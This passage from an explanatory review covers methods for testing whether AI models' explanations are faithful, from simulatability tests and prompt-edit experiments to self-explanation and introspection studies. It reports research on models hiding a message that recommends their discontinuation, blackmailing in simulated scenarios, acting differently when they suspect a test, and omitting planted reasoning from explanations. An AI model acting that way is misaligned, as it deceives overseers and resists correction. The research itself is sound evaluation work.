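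If the new input differs too much from the original, the test may measure knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A predictor can tell from the explanation that the model will compare the weights, but also needs to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. As Mayne and colleagues allowed more features to differ, Qwen 3 32B's score fell steadily.

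Chen and colleagues told their human predictors to follow the model's explanation and fill any gaps with their own knowledge. This makes the task clearer but can penalise a consistent model. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, a person will expect it to answer that pigs can too. But a model that mistakenly classifies pigs as non-omnivores will answer that they cannot, and its explanation will score lower even though the answer is consistent with it.

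New inputs can also be incoherent. Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one concept at a time, and it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's response to an impossible patient is poor evidence of how it judges real ones. The researchers avoided this by taking both questions in each pair from the same dataset, where each combination of features had occurred.

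### Predictors that do not need the explanation

Language models are inexpensive predictors, but they often do the task so well on their own that they don't use the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this with classifiers that sorted texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. They chose test texts so that each classifier was right on half and wrong on half. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore match the classifier on 50% of them.

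In several datasets, predictors who knew only the task and the names of the categories matched the classifier more than 70% of the time, so they must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. In one test, the predictors had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained "dentist" with relevant terms such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed academic terms such as "professor" and "Ph.D." as evidence against it. Both methods had an average score of 71.2%.

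Hiding the category names creates a different problem. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", the predictor can do well just because the explanation reveals what Class 0 means. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that gave only the real names and no information about how the classifier worked. It beat every real method they compared it with. They recommend including such a dummy in every test of this kind, along with harder tasks and more of the classifier's mistakes. Their predictors were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

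Stronger predictors also gain less from explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65% to 77%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79% to 84%. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement gives scores of about 34% and 23%, so the score still depends on the predictor. The five predictors mostly agreed on which models gave better explanations, which makes comparisons between models more trustworthy than any single score.

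Some of the benefit came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which tended to predict that a slight difference between two questions would change the answer. When the tested model gave the same answer to both, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. An explanation could reduce this error by revealing which features matter, or just by making the first answer seem better supported.

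### Turning an explanation into a predictor

One way to avoid these problems is to do without an observer. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn explanations directly into predictions by adding up the effects they assign to each feature. Suppose a model's average prediction for the price of a house is £200,000, and an explanation attributes an increase of £20,000 to a third bedroom and a decrease of £15,000 to a busy road. The resulting prediction for a house with both is £205,000, which we can compare with the model's own.

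They tested LIME and three other methods on 13 real datasets and four types of model. Partial dependence plots set a feature to each possible value in turn and average the model's predictions. Accumulated local effects add up the results of small changes to a feature. SHAP divides each individual prediction among the features. The table gives the R² between each method's predictions and the model's.

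| Method | R² of the explanation | R² after scrambling the effects | R² after rescaling each feature's effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence plots | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Scrambling kept the sizes of a feature's effects but assigned them to the wrong values, for example by giving the effect of five bedrooms to a house with one. Every score then fell below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than always guessing the average, so the test does depend on the content of the explanation. LIME came last partly because it underestimated the effects, and rescaling them closed most of the gap. SHAP lost its lead on datasets created with unrelated features, where partial dependence plots did slightly better.

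The test also revealed a mistake in the researchers' own work. For models that predict a number, the standard LIME software stores two copies of its weights with opposite signs. Reading the wrong copy reverses every effect, so that an extra bedroom appears to lower the price. Ranking features by the size of their weights would not reveal the error, because the sizes are the same in both copies. It showed up because the reversed explanations predicted the model's outputs less accurately than simply using the model's average output. Selbæk and Hammer now check the software on a model whose output is known to rise with a particular feature.

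Other ways of grading explanations can miss much worse damage. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately corrupted explanations and checked whether common measures scored the originals higher. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few features scored the corrupted version higher about two-thirds of the time. Scoring by prediction rated the original higher 97% of the time, about as often as the best existing measure. But predicting by adding up the effects of features misses the effects of combinations, and LIME's formulas have the same limitation. A person might also be unable to use an explanation that spreads its predictive information over forty features.

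### Right predictions for the wrong reason

An explanation can predict well on every tested input and still name the wrong cause. Suppose a model judges the risk that breast cancer will return by whether a patient has gone through menopause, but cites her age as the reason. Age and menopause usually go together, so someone who uses the explanation to predict the model's judgements will usually be right. A 38-year-old who had an early menopause would expose the mistake, but a test set might contain few patients like her. Taking test questions from real data keeps them coherent, but it preserves the correlations that let a wrong explanation predict well.

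An explainer can also score well without access to the system's reasoning, by knowing which reasons are common. Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders could similarly guess what would make an applicant seem intelligent. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer scored only about two to four percentage points lower than the tested models' own explanations.

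A poor score also doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could read it and predict the model's next answer.

A test can show that an explanation is wrong without identifying the real cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and its explanation treated her occupation as the dominant factor. It made the opposite prediction about an executive who was black and divorced but otherwise identical. Both women were executives, so the explanation misled the predictors. But because race and marital status changed together, the pair cannot show whether one of them or the combination made the difference. Testing that would require changing them separately.

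## Changing the input to test a proposed cause

Experiments that change one feature of an input at a time are easy to automate. If the output changes reliably, something in the edit caused the change, though it may not be the feature the observer meant to test.

### One investigation from start to finish

*Would this change your answer?*, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for odd behaviour in a language model and works out what in the prompt causes it. CHIVE runs the model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. Claude investigates behaviour that scores at least 3 and appears in at least 30% of the responses. Before any experiment, it writes a yes-or-no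 question that defines the behaviour. The question stays fixed so that Claude cannot redefine the behaviour to suit the results.

Next, the investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses. Another model then answers the fixed question for every response, and the result is the change in the share of "yes" answers. After the investigator writes an explanation, a separate judge checks that each edit changed what it was supposed to change and scores the evidence from 1 to 10. In their evaluations, Karvonen and colleagues used only investigations that scored at least 8. The judge is another copy of Claude Opus 4.6, so it may miss the same errors as the investigator.

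In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. If max is 10 and min is 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9.

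The names min and max were an obvious possible cause, because programmers usually use them for the ends of a range, but here max is a multiplier and min is an amount to add. The table shows what happened when the investigator changed the names and other parts of the prompt.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
| Names changed to a and b | 3% |
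| Names changed to a and min | 17% |
| Names changed to max and offset | 7% |
| Names changed to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Names changed to range and offset | 20% |
| Names changed to upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what max and min do | 73% |
| Request added to find bugs in the function | 43% |

With the names a and b, only one response in 30 was wrong, although the code did the same thing. Using only max or only min caused few mistakes. The names "upper" and "lower" brought back much of the problem, so it is not specific to the words max and min. The rest of the script was not the cause, because Gemma made the mistake just as often without it.

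Karvonen and colleagues turn these experiments into claims that a given edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the claims in between. This gap reduces the risk of mislabelling a claim by chance. If the true rate is 50% both before and after an edit, two batches of 30 responses will typically differ by about ten points but almost never by 50. The claim about renaming the parameters to a and b counts as true because that edit reduced the error rate by 83 points, while removing the rest of the script changed it by only 7 points, which makes that claim false.

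An investigation costs about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Finding the behaviour costs 20 cents and the experiments cost 96 cents. Another 75 cents pays for the judge to review the evidence five times, more than the researchers think necessary.

The researchers trust the measured outcomes because anyone can run an edited prompt and count the responses. They do not treat the written explanations as established, because a language model writes them and many probably omit or misstate some of the causes. The report on Gemma illustrates the problem. It rejects the idea that Gemma was avoiding bugs to stay helpful, because the mistake persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But asking for bugs cut the error rate from 87% to 43%, too large a change to count as no effect under the researchers' own thresholds. The report also concludes that the names created an expectation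 that overrode Gemma's arithmetic. The experiments show that the names mattered, but not what happened inside the model between reading them and giving the wrong range.

An experiment can also show that a plausible explanation is false. In another investigation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the investigator changed the default to "testchannel_abc123", Gemma stopped looking up xqc. Because xqc is also a famous streamer, an observer who hadn't seen this result might have concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity as an example.

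### Varying many factors at random

CHIVE explains one behaviour on one prompt. To learn what makes a class of behaviour more likely, researchers can vary many features at random and separate their effects statistically. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Propensity Inference* for unsanctioned behaviour, where a model acts on its own initiative against norms or people's intentions. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems.

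The researchers built 11 simulated environments, mostly workplaces. In one, the model chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one of the messages recommends discontinuing the model. Hiding that message counts as unsanctioned behaviour. The researchers then varied 12 factors. Six are strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system working out how to achieve its goals:

- whether the prompt gives the model a goal
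- whether that goal conflicts with what people in the scenario want
- whether someone plans to replace or restrict the model
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether the model's written reasoning is private

The non-strategic factors are the date, the amount of irrelevant material, the label on the section where the model writes its reasoning, and instructions about reasoning, acting independently and avoiding misaligned behaviour.

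Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, setting the factors at random and independently of one another. On average, scenarios with a goal conflict therefore had the same mix of other factors as those without one.

To estimate each factor's effect, they used Bayesian generalised linear models, which work with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The statistical model gives every AI model a baseline in each environment, and each factor multiplies the odds by some amount. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, goal instructions and goal conflicts each had an effect of roughly 1.5. If the baseline were 1 to 9, a goal conflict would raise the odds to 1.5 to 9, a chance of 14%. Adding a goal instruction would raise them to 2.25 to 9,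 a chance of 20%. In symbols,

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))),

where b sets the baseline and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the effect of the current setting of factor i. An effect of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 1.5, because exp(0.41) is about 1.5. As Bayesian inverse planning does with goals, these models give each possible size of an effect a probability.

The formula assumes that a factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. This assumption would not hold for Gemma's mistake. If we treat a, b and offset as equally neutral names, the separate results for max and min would lead us to expect a wrong range about 30% of the time when both are present, but the actual rate was 87%. Järviniemi and colleagues checked a few combinations of factors for effects like this and found nothing significant.

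The researchers also had to avoid circular analysis, which means using a result to design the experiment that is supposed to test it. The models typically never misbehaved in the first scenarios, so the researchers had to revise the scenarios until the models did. Suppose someone writes a scenario in which a model faces replacement and keeps adjusting the wording until the model misbehaves. The final wording may work partly by luck, and only in combination with the threat of replacement. Removing the threat will then probably reduce the misbehaviour, but almost any other change might reduce it too, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model was trying to preserve itself.

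Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This precaution is good but incomplete, because goal conflicts were present in 75% of the combinations and the revisions may have suited those scenarios best. The researchers also designed every environment to provoke misbehaviour, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.

To compare the strategic and non-strategic factors, they measured how much each group improved the statistical model's fit to the data. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors add 60 units if they are added first and 50 if they are added last, an average of 55, so their share is 55%. In the real data, their share was slightly over half overall, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 AI models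 with enough data.

This rough equality depends on which factors the researchers chose, as UK AISI acknowledges. The effects of individual factors are easier to interpret. Of the clear effects that goal instructions and goal conflicts had, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not choosing it for its consequences. But the scenarios often gave this information less prominence than the conflicts, so the models may have missed it.

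Much of the effect of goal conflicts on the more capable models came from one environment, in which an employee asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked for confirmation first. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent, but asking could also be good judgement. When they excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, goal instructions and goal conflicts had much smaller effects on the more capable half of the models. Even a reliable effect would not establish the motive, since a conflict might give a model a reason to misbehave or just draw its attention to the opportunity.

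### Edits that change several things at once

Changing a patient from male to female in a medical question also changes the wording, and the model may be reacting to the wording rather than the gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

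The paraphrase is a control edit, like a placebo in a drug trial. It should change about as much text as the real edit, because paraphrasing more of the text changes more answers. In one test, Yang and colleagues asked a small model whether patients could manage their condition at home. Paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of the model's answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

They then used matched control edits to re-examine a study that had reported that gender and writing style affected models' medical advice. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were still statistically significant. All five involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations, and came from the smaller of the two models tested. Swapping or removing the patient's gender had no detectable effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

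The method can detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues asked the same models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's. In a separate test, changing a biography from male to female lowered a model's odds of labelling the person a professor rather than a nurse by about 40%, but rarely changed the final label. Still, the medical comparisons could have missed a small effect of gender, because they used only 100 cases and because a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning, which makes the control edit too strict.

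Control edits can also strengthen the case for a proposed cause. In *ACE-Align* (2026), researchers asked language models to answer surveys as imaginary people. Changing whether the person had been to college shifted the answers far more than changing an identification letter or the initial of the person's name.

Language models often write the edits, and they may alter the tone or grammar along with the intended feature. *RATE* (2024) reports that reading the rewritten texts reliably confirms the intended change but often misses unintended ones, so a separate check helps. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus changed the gender in biographies, including names inside email addresses, and Claude Sonnet compared each new version with the original. In CHIVE, a model without access to an experiment's result flags edits that change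 several things, which removes about a tenth of the claims.

Deleting part of a prompt can leave the model with a different task. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model correctly answered 1 hour to an arithmetic problem about workers assembling a puzzle. When the researchers deleted the requirement to convert the units, the model usually answered 60. Every answer had changed, so the conversion seemed to be the most influential part of the prompt, even though 60 minutes is the same as 1 hour. When they deleted the numbers needed for the calculation, the model guessed, and four of its five guesses were 1, so the numbers seemed to matter little. Replacing them with different numbers would have been a better test.

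Sometimes changing one thing about an input unavoidably changes another. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), researchers showed models a hint in favour of one answer and asked them to explain a fixed answer. Moving the hint to another option also changed whether the hint agreed with the fixed answer, so the experiment could not separate the two effects. If a question has at least three options, one solution is to move the hint between two options that both differ from the fixed answer.

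### Edits that make the scene look like a test

Adding a threat or a conflict can make a scenario look staged. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion that the scenario was staged in 30% of the transcripts that Järviniemi and colleagues checked. Across the three Claude 4.5 models, a goal conflict multiplied the odds of such remarks by up to about two. If these models behave differently when they suspect a test, some of the apparent effect of a conflict may come from suspicion. The researchers considered estimating how much suspicion affected behaviour, but their data were too weak.

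The first remedy is to measure suspicion before and after the edit. *Value Leakage* (2026) had a language model read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and rate the signs of suspicion from 1 to 7. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also tested whether models could tell evaluation scenarios from records of the institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming assistant. If an edit changes behaviour but not suspicion, suspicion is a less likely explanation. If it changes both, the experimenter can make the scenario more realistic, or add a control edit that looks just as artificial but lacks the proposed cause.

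These remedies have limits. A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, and some high-stakes tasks look suspicious however realistic the details are, because people probably do not yet give models such work.

An unnatural edit can also hide a real cause. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in the written reasoning of models that sometimes blackmailed someone in a simulated scenario. Handwritten replacements had little effect, often because the model ignored them or quickly returned to its earlier plan. Having the model generate a different sentence at the same point reduced blackmail by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence.

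### Unstable behaviour and lucky results

A model's behaviour sometimes changes for no apparent reason. For example, a model that usually names a story's heroine Sarah may switch to Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. An experimenter learns very little from running each version of the prompt once, so CHIVE collects 30 responses.

Repeated sampling measures how much responses vary when the prompt stays the same, but not how much they depend on its exact wording. Yang and colleagues ran each of their medical prompts ten times and found that 14 of 24 effects were larger than the ordinary variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when they compared the edits with matched paraphrases. The remedy is to write the same edit in several ways. CHIVE has another agent redo each edit from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and discards the roughly 10%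 of claims that do not hold up.

Someone who tries enough edits will eventually find one that seems to work. If none of 120 edits has any real effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will still pick out about six. Yang and colleagues used a stricter threshold to allow for this.

Writing down predictions and methods before collecting the data also helps readers distinguish a successful prediction from an explanation fitted to the results afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues published their research questions and planned analysis in advance, then listed their departures from the plan, such as dropping three models that were too expensive to run.

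### Causes that back each other up

Suppose a request mentions poison and also states an intention to hurt someone, and either would be enough to make a model refuse. If an observer removes only one of them, the model still refuses because of the other. An observer who tests each removal separately could wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so taking away just one makes no difference.

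Mueller writes about the internal parts of neural networks, where redundancy is common. For example, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, still chose the right name to complete a sentence on 98% of prompts after 15 features that helped it do so were disabled. Features of a prompt can be redundant in the same way.

The remedy is to test combinations. If removing both the poison and the intention gets an answer, at least one of them matters. Adding each one separately to a harmless request will show whether it is enough to cause a refusal. Gemma's mistake, by contrast, depended on both max and min, so removing either nearly eliminated it.

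Ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. Mueller suggests building up combinations step by step, and adding absent features as well as removing present ones.

More precise measurements also help. Causes in a neural network usually add up, so removing one still weakens the effect slightly. If removing the mention of poison lowers the chance of refusal from 95% to 85%, an observer who can see the model's probabilities will notice at once. Some companies do not reveal these probabilities, and an observer who can only count refusals would need about 140 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

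Other proposed causes are hard to isolate with any edit. For example, researchers may suspect that a model bypassed a security restriction because it believed it had permission. They can rewrite the prompt to forbid the bypass, but this changes the model's instructions as well as its beliefs about them. If the model then obeys, it may be responding to the new instruction, even if it never believed it had permission.

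## Asking the system to explain itself

The easiest way to try to find out why a language model gave an answer is to ask it. Its reply, called a self-explanation, usually sounds sensible, but that is little evidence that it is true, because another model or a person could read the same conversation and come up with much the same explanation.

The model has one possible advantage over such a stranger. When it writes its explanation, its layers process the earlier text again and produce the same activations that led to the original answer, so information about the real cause could reach the explanation. This is possible even if, as Sarkar objects, a self-explanation is just more text prediction, because text prediction can draw on anything in the activations. Only experiments can show whether the explanation actually uses information about the real cause.

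### Leaving out a planted hint

Researchers can tell that an explanation leaves out the cause only if they already know the cause. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a known cause by adding a cue to the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If removing the cue changes the model's answer, the cue influenced that answer. The models followed such cues but did not mention them in their chain of thought, the reasoning they wrote out before answering.

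*Would this change your answer?* includes a recent version that uses exam questions and cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers ran each question ten times with the cue and ten times without. They then asked the model why it had given the answer the cue suggested, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to explain the same answer as an outsider. The table shows how often the explanations cited the cue.

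| Who explained the answer | Cited the cue when it had changed the answer | Cited the cue when it had made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 9% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 90% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 38% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 91% | 36% |

If we count both kinds of case equally, Qwen3-8B was right about itself roughly 54% of the time, while Claude, the outsider, was right 74% of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 68% and 78%. Claude did not need to see inside either model, because it could read a professor's opinion in the prompt and guess that the opinion had mattered. The same approach failed on another task, in which users described a dispute and added their own view of whether the person telling the story was at fault. Claude attributed the model's verdict to the user's view every time, whether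 or not that view had made a difference.

An untrained model's account of itself also depends on how someone asks for it. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether its answer to an exam question would change without the cue, rather than why it had given that answer, it replied yes 99% of the time, even when the answer would have stayed the same. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time when asked a similar question in a different format. These replies seem to reflect the question more than any information the model had about itself.

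Planted hints are also becoming less useful as a test. Mayne and colleagues point out that these hints mislead newer models less often, which leaves fewer explanations to check.

### Injecting a thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the cause of an answer in the chain of thought itself. They gave three models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". Each request had an item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a hint at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continued as if it had written the hint. The hint's reason for leaving out Einstein was either extreme (hatred for humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name). Afterwards, they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. They collected 45,000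 answers and 30,000 explanations.

| Model | Included the item with no hint | Included it after an extreme hint | Included it after a plausible hint | Disclosed the extreme hint | Disclosed the plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The hints clearly changed the answers, so a chain of thought can influence what a model does. Yet over 90% of the explanations that followed an extreme hint did not mention it. Many gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields.

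Hao and colleagues checked that their judge, another language model, could recognise a disclosure by inserting a true reason for leaving out Newton, that he lived centuries too early. The models gave that reason more than 95% of the time. Someone with no access to the models' reasoning would give the same answer, so this control shows that the judge works, but not that models can report their own reasoning.

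The figures for DeepSeek-R1 may also be too low. The researchers asked for an explanation after every hint, even if the answer still included Einstein and there was nothing to disclose. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the item in only 56% of answers after a plausible hint, so its disclosure rate among those answers could be as high as 63%. After an extreme hint, that rate could be at most 7%.

Qwen3-235B disclosed most of the plausible hints but few of the extreme ones, although both were in its reasoning. It could evidently use what was there, so lack of access does not explain why it left out the hatred of humans. Training against hateful statements might explain the omission, in which case the substitute reason was closer to concealment than to confabulation. Hao and colleagues found activation patterns associated with sycophancy and dishonesty during these explanations. But the correlations they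 report, 0.56 and 0.41, are the highest for any item, so they are weak evidence of a motive.

A chain of thought can also omit a cause that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* describes a user who asked Qwen3-8B for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model described a Wilson who wanted peace. When the researchers replaced Wilson with a fictional name, only 3 of 30 responses described a character who wanted peace. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request, but in 27 of the 30 original responses, its reasoning did not mention how to portray him at all.

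### Asking what would have changed the answer

A user can also ask what would have led the model to a different answer. Suppose a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, but would classify him as low risk if his blood pressure were 110 or lower. The most informative reply is 110. A reply of 80 is true but reveals little about the model's threshold, and a reply of 130 is false.

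Researchers asked seven language models how a case would have to change for the model's prediction to change. They had already collected each model's predictions for every case in three datasets, so they knew which changes would work. When they asked for a change that would alter the prediction, the models nearly always named one that did, but it was often much larger than necessary. When they asked for the *smallest* such change, the models usually named one that was too small to work. The models' written reasoning showed no attempt to predict how they would respond to the altered case, and telling them to try barely helped. One possible reason is that developers train models to predict the world but rarely train them to predict their own behaviour.

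### Comparing the model with an informed outsider

A model might have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks, and still explain itself badly when asked. Nisbett and Wilson's standard suggests testing for privileged access by checking whether the model is more accurate about itself than an outsider is. The outsider must be equally well informed, because otherwise the model could be more accurate just from having seen more examples of its own behaviour.

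Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this comparison by asking models about answers they had not yet given. In one test, a model had to predict the second character of its own completion of a sentence that began "Early in 1931, the". If the model would write "Kingdom of Nejd", the right reply is "i". The models had to reply without a chain of thought. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of prompts it had not trained on.

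The researchers then trained both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the same examples of how Llama behaved. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers later trained a model to behave differently, its predictions about itself changed to match, without further training in prediction.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report a property of it. But a model that can predict what it will say may still not know why it will say it. A shopper might correctly predict that they will choose the right-most stockings and still think the reason is quality. Similarly, a model can say it adds numbers by the method taught in schools when it internally uses another. Binder and colleagues also found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves when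 the questions were about the influence of hints, and that they struggled to predict longer outputs, such as stories.

Li and colleagues did find that a model can have an advantage in predicting what affects its own output. They added hints to exam questions and trained models to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and what the new answer would be. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B with the same training and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without it. In another test, the researchers replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations and asked what would happen to its output. Qwen3-8B was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

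Mayne and colleagues did not train their models to explain themselves. The models' own explanations still scored about two to four percentage points higher than explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. This held in every family of models, even when the unrelated models were stronger. Each family's own explanations had an average Normalized Simulatability Gain of 30% to 36%.

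An outsider's explanation was therefore about 90% as useful as the model's own. The model's remaining advantage may not require introspection either. Models that reason before answering can draw on that reasoning, which the outsider never saw. This cannot account for the advantage of the Gemma models, which do not reason first. A model's general opinions could also shape both its answers and its explanations. A model that has learned that cholesterol matters a great deal in heart disease will probably rely on cholesterol and also cite it, without having observed itself relying on it.

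### Similarity instead of self-knowledge

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that a model may predict itself well without introspecting, because no other model resembles it as closely. Similarly, identical twins who grew up together might predict each other's choices better than a well-informed stranger could, though neither can read the other's mind.

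They tested this with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's probabilities for the two sentences show directly which it favours, and by how much:

Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better and made the same calculation with the probabilities of its two possible replies. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its replies should match its own Δdirect better than they match a near-identical model's.

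Some of the 21 models in the study differed from each other only in the random numbers used at the start of training. A model's replies matched the probabilities of these nearly identical models about as well as they matched its own. The more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model did not detectably improve the match. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. The models had understood the questions, since both their replies and their probabilities usually favoured the grammatical sentence.

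The two studies do not contradict each other, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before training. But Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and similarity could account for some of Llama's 17-point lead. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that similarity matters. They trained several models to describe which inputs activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on itself, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But the older Llama 3 8B, a close relative, scored 77.0, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B. Their experiment with hints compared only Qwen and Llama, so it did not test whether a relative of Qwen would have done equally well.

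*Would this change your answer?* repeated the comparison with the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on a much wider range of behaviour, most of it from real conversations. One copy of each model was trained on 23,944 claims about how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and another copy on the same number of claims about the other model. Each model predicted these effects for the other as well as the other did for itself. Self-knowledge may be fragile, or it may emerge only after a model has learned the general patterns in its behaviour, which takes more examples when the behaviour is varied.

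### Noticing that something is odd

Some experiments ask models about their internal states directly. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for calling the results introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way the input alone cannot account for. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the model represents facts about its own states rather than merely reacting to them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large meets the first condition but not the second.

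Singh and colleagues found that one popular experiment fails to show even privileged access. Researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the activations they produce in a model, show the model some examples from each group, and ask it to sort new sentences. A model that succeeds appears to know its own activations. But the sentences described actions such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her, and the groups largely matched the meaning of the words. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models or better. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on activations that did not track the meaning, the models did little better than always picking the larger group.

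In another experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude sometimes did, with few false alarms. The model cannot infer the injection from its input, so the experiment does test privileged access. Singh and colleagues repeated it with open models, because they could not get the version of Claude that Lindsey had used, and added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept but nothing was injected. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections, but they often reported an injection in the prompt-only trials too. When the researchers asked them to choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and neither, Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly chose neither.

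The models may only have noticed that something was unusual. To find out why a model refused a request, an observer does not need the model to meet the stricter condition, as long as its report depends on the real cause. But if an odd prompt can also lead a model to report tampering, the observer cannot tell from the report whether the cause was tampering or the prompt.

### Training models to explain themselves

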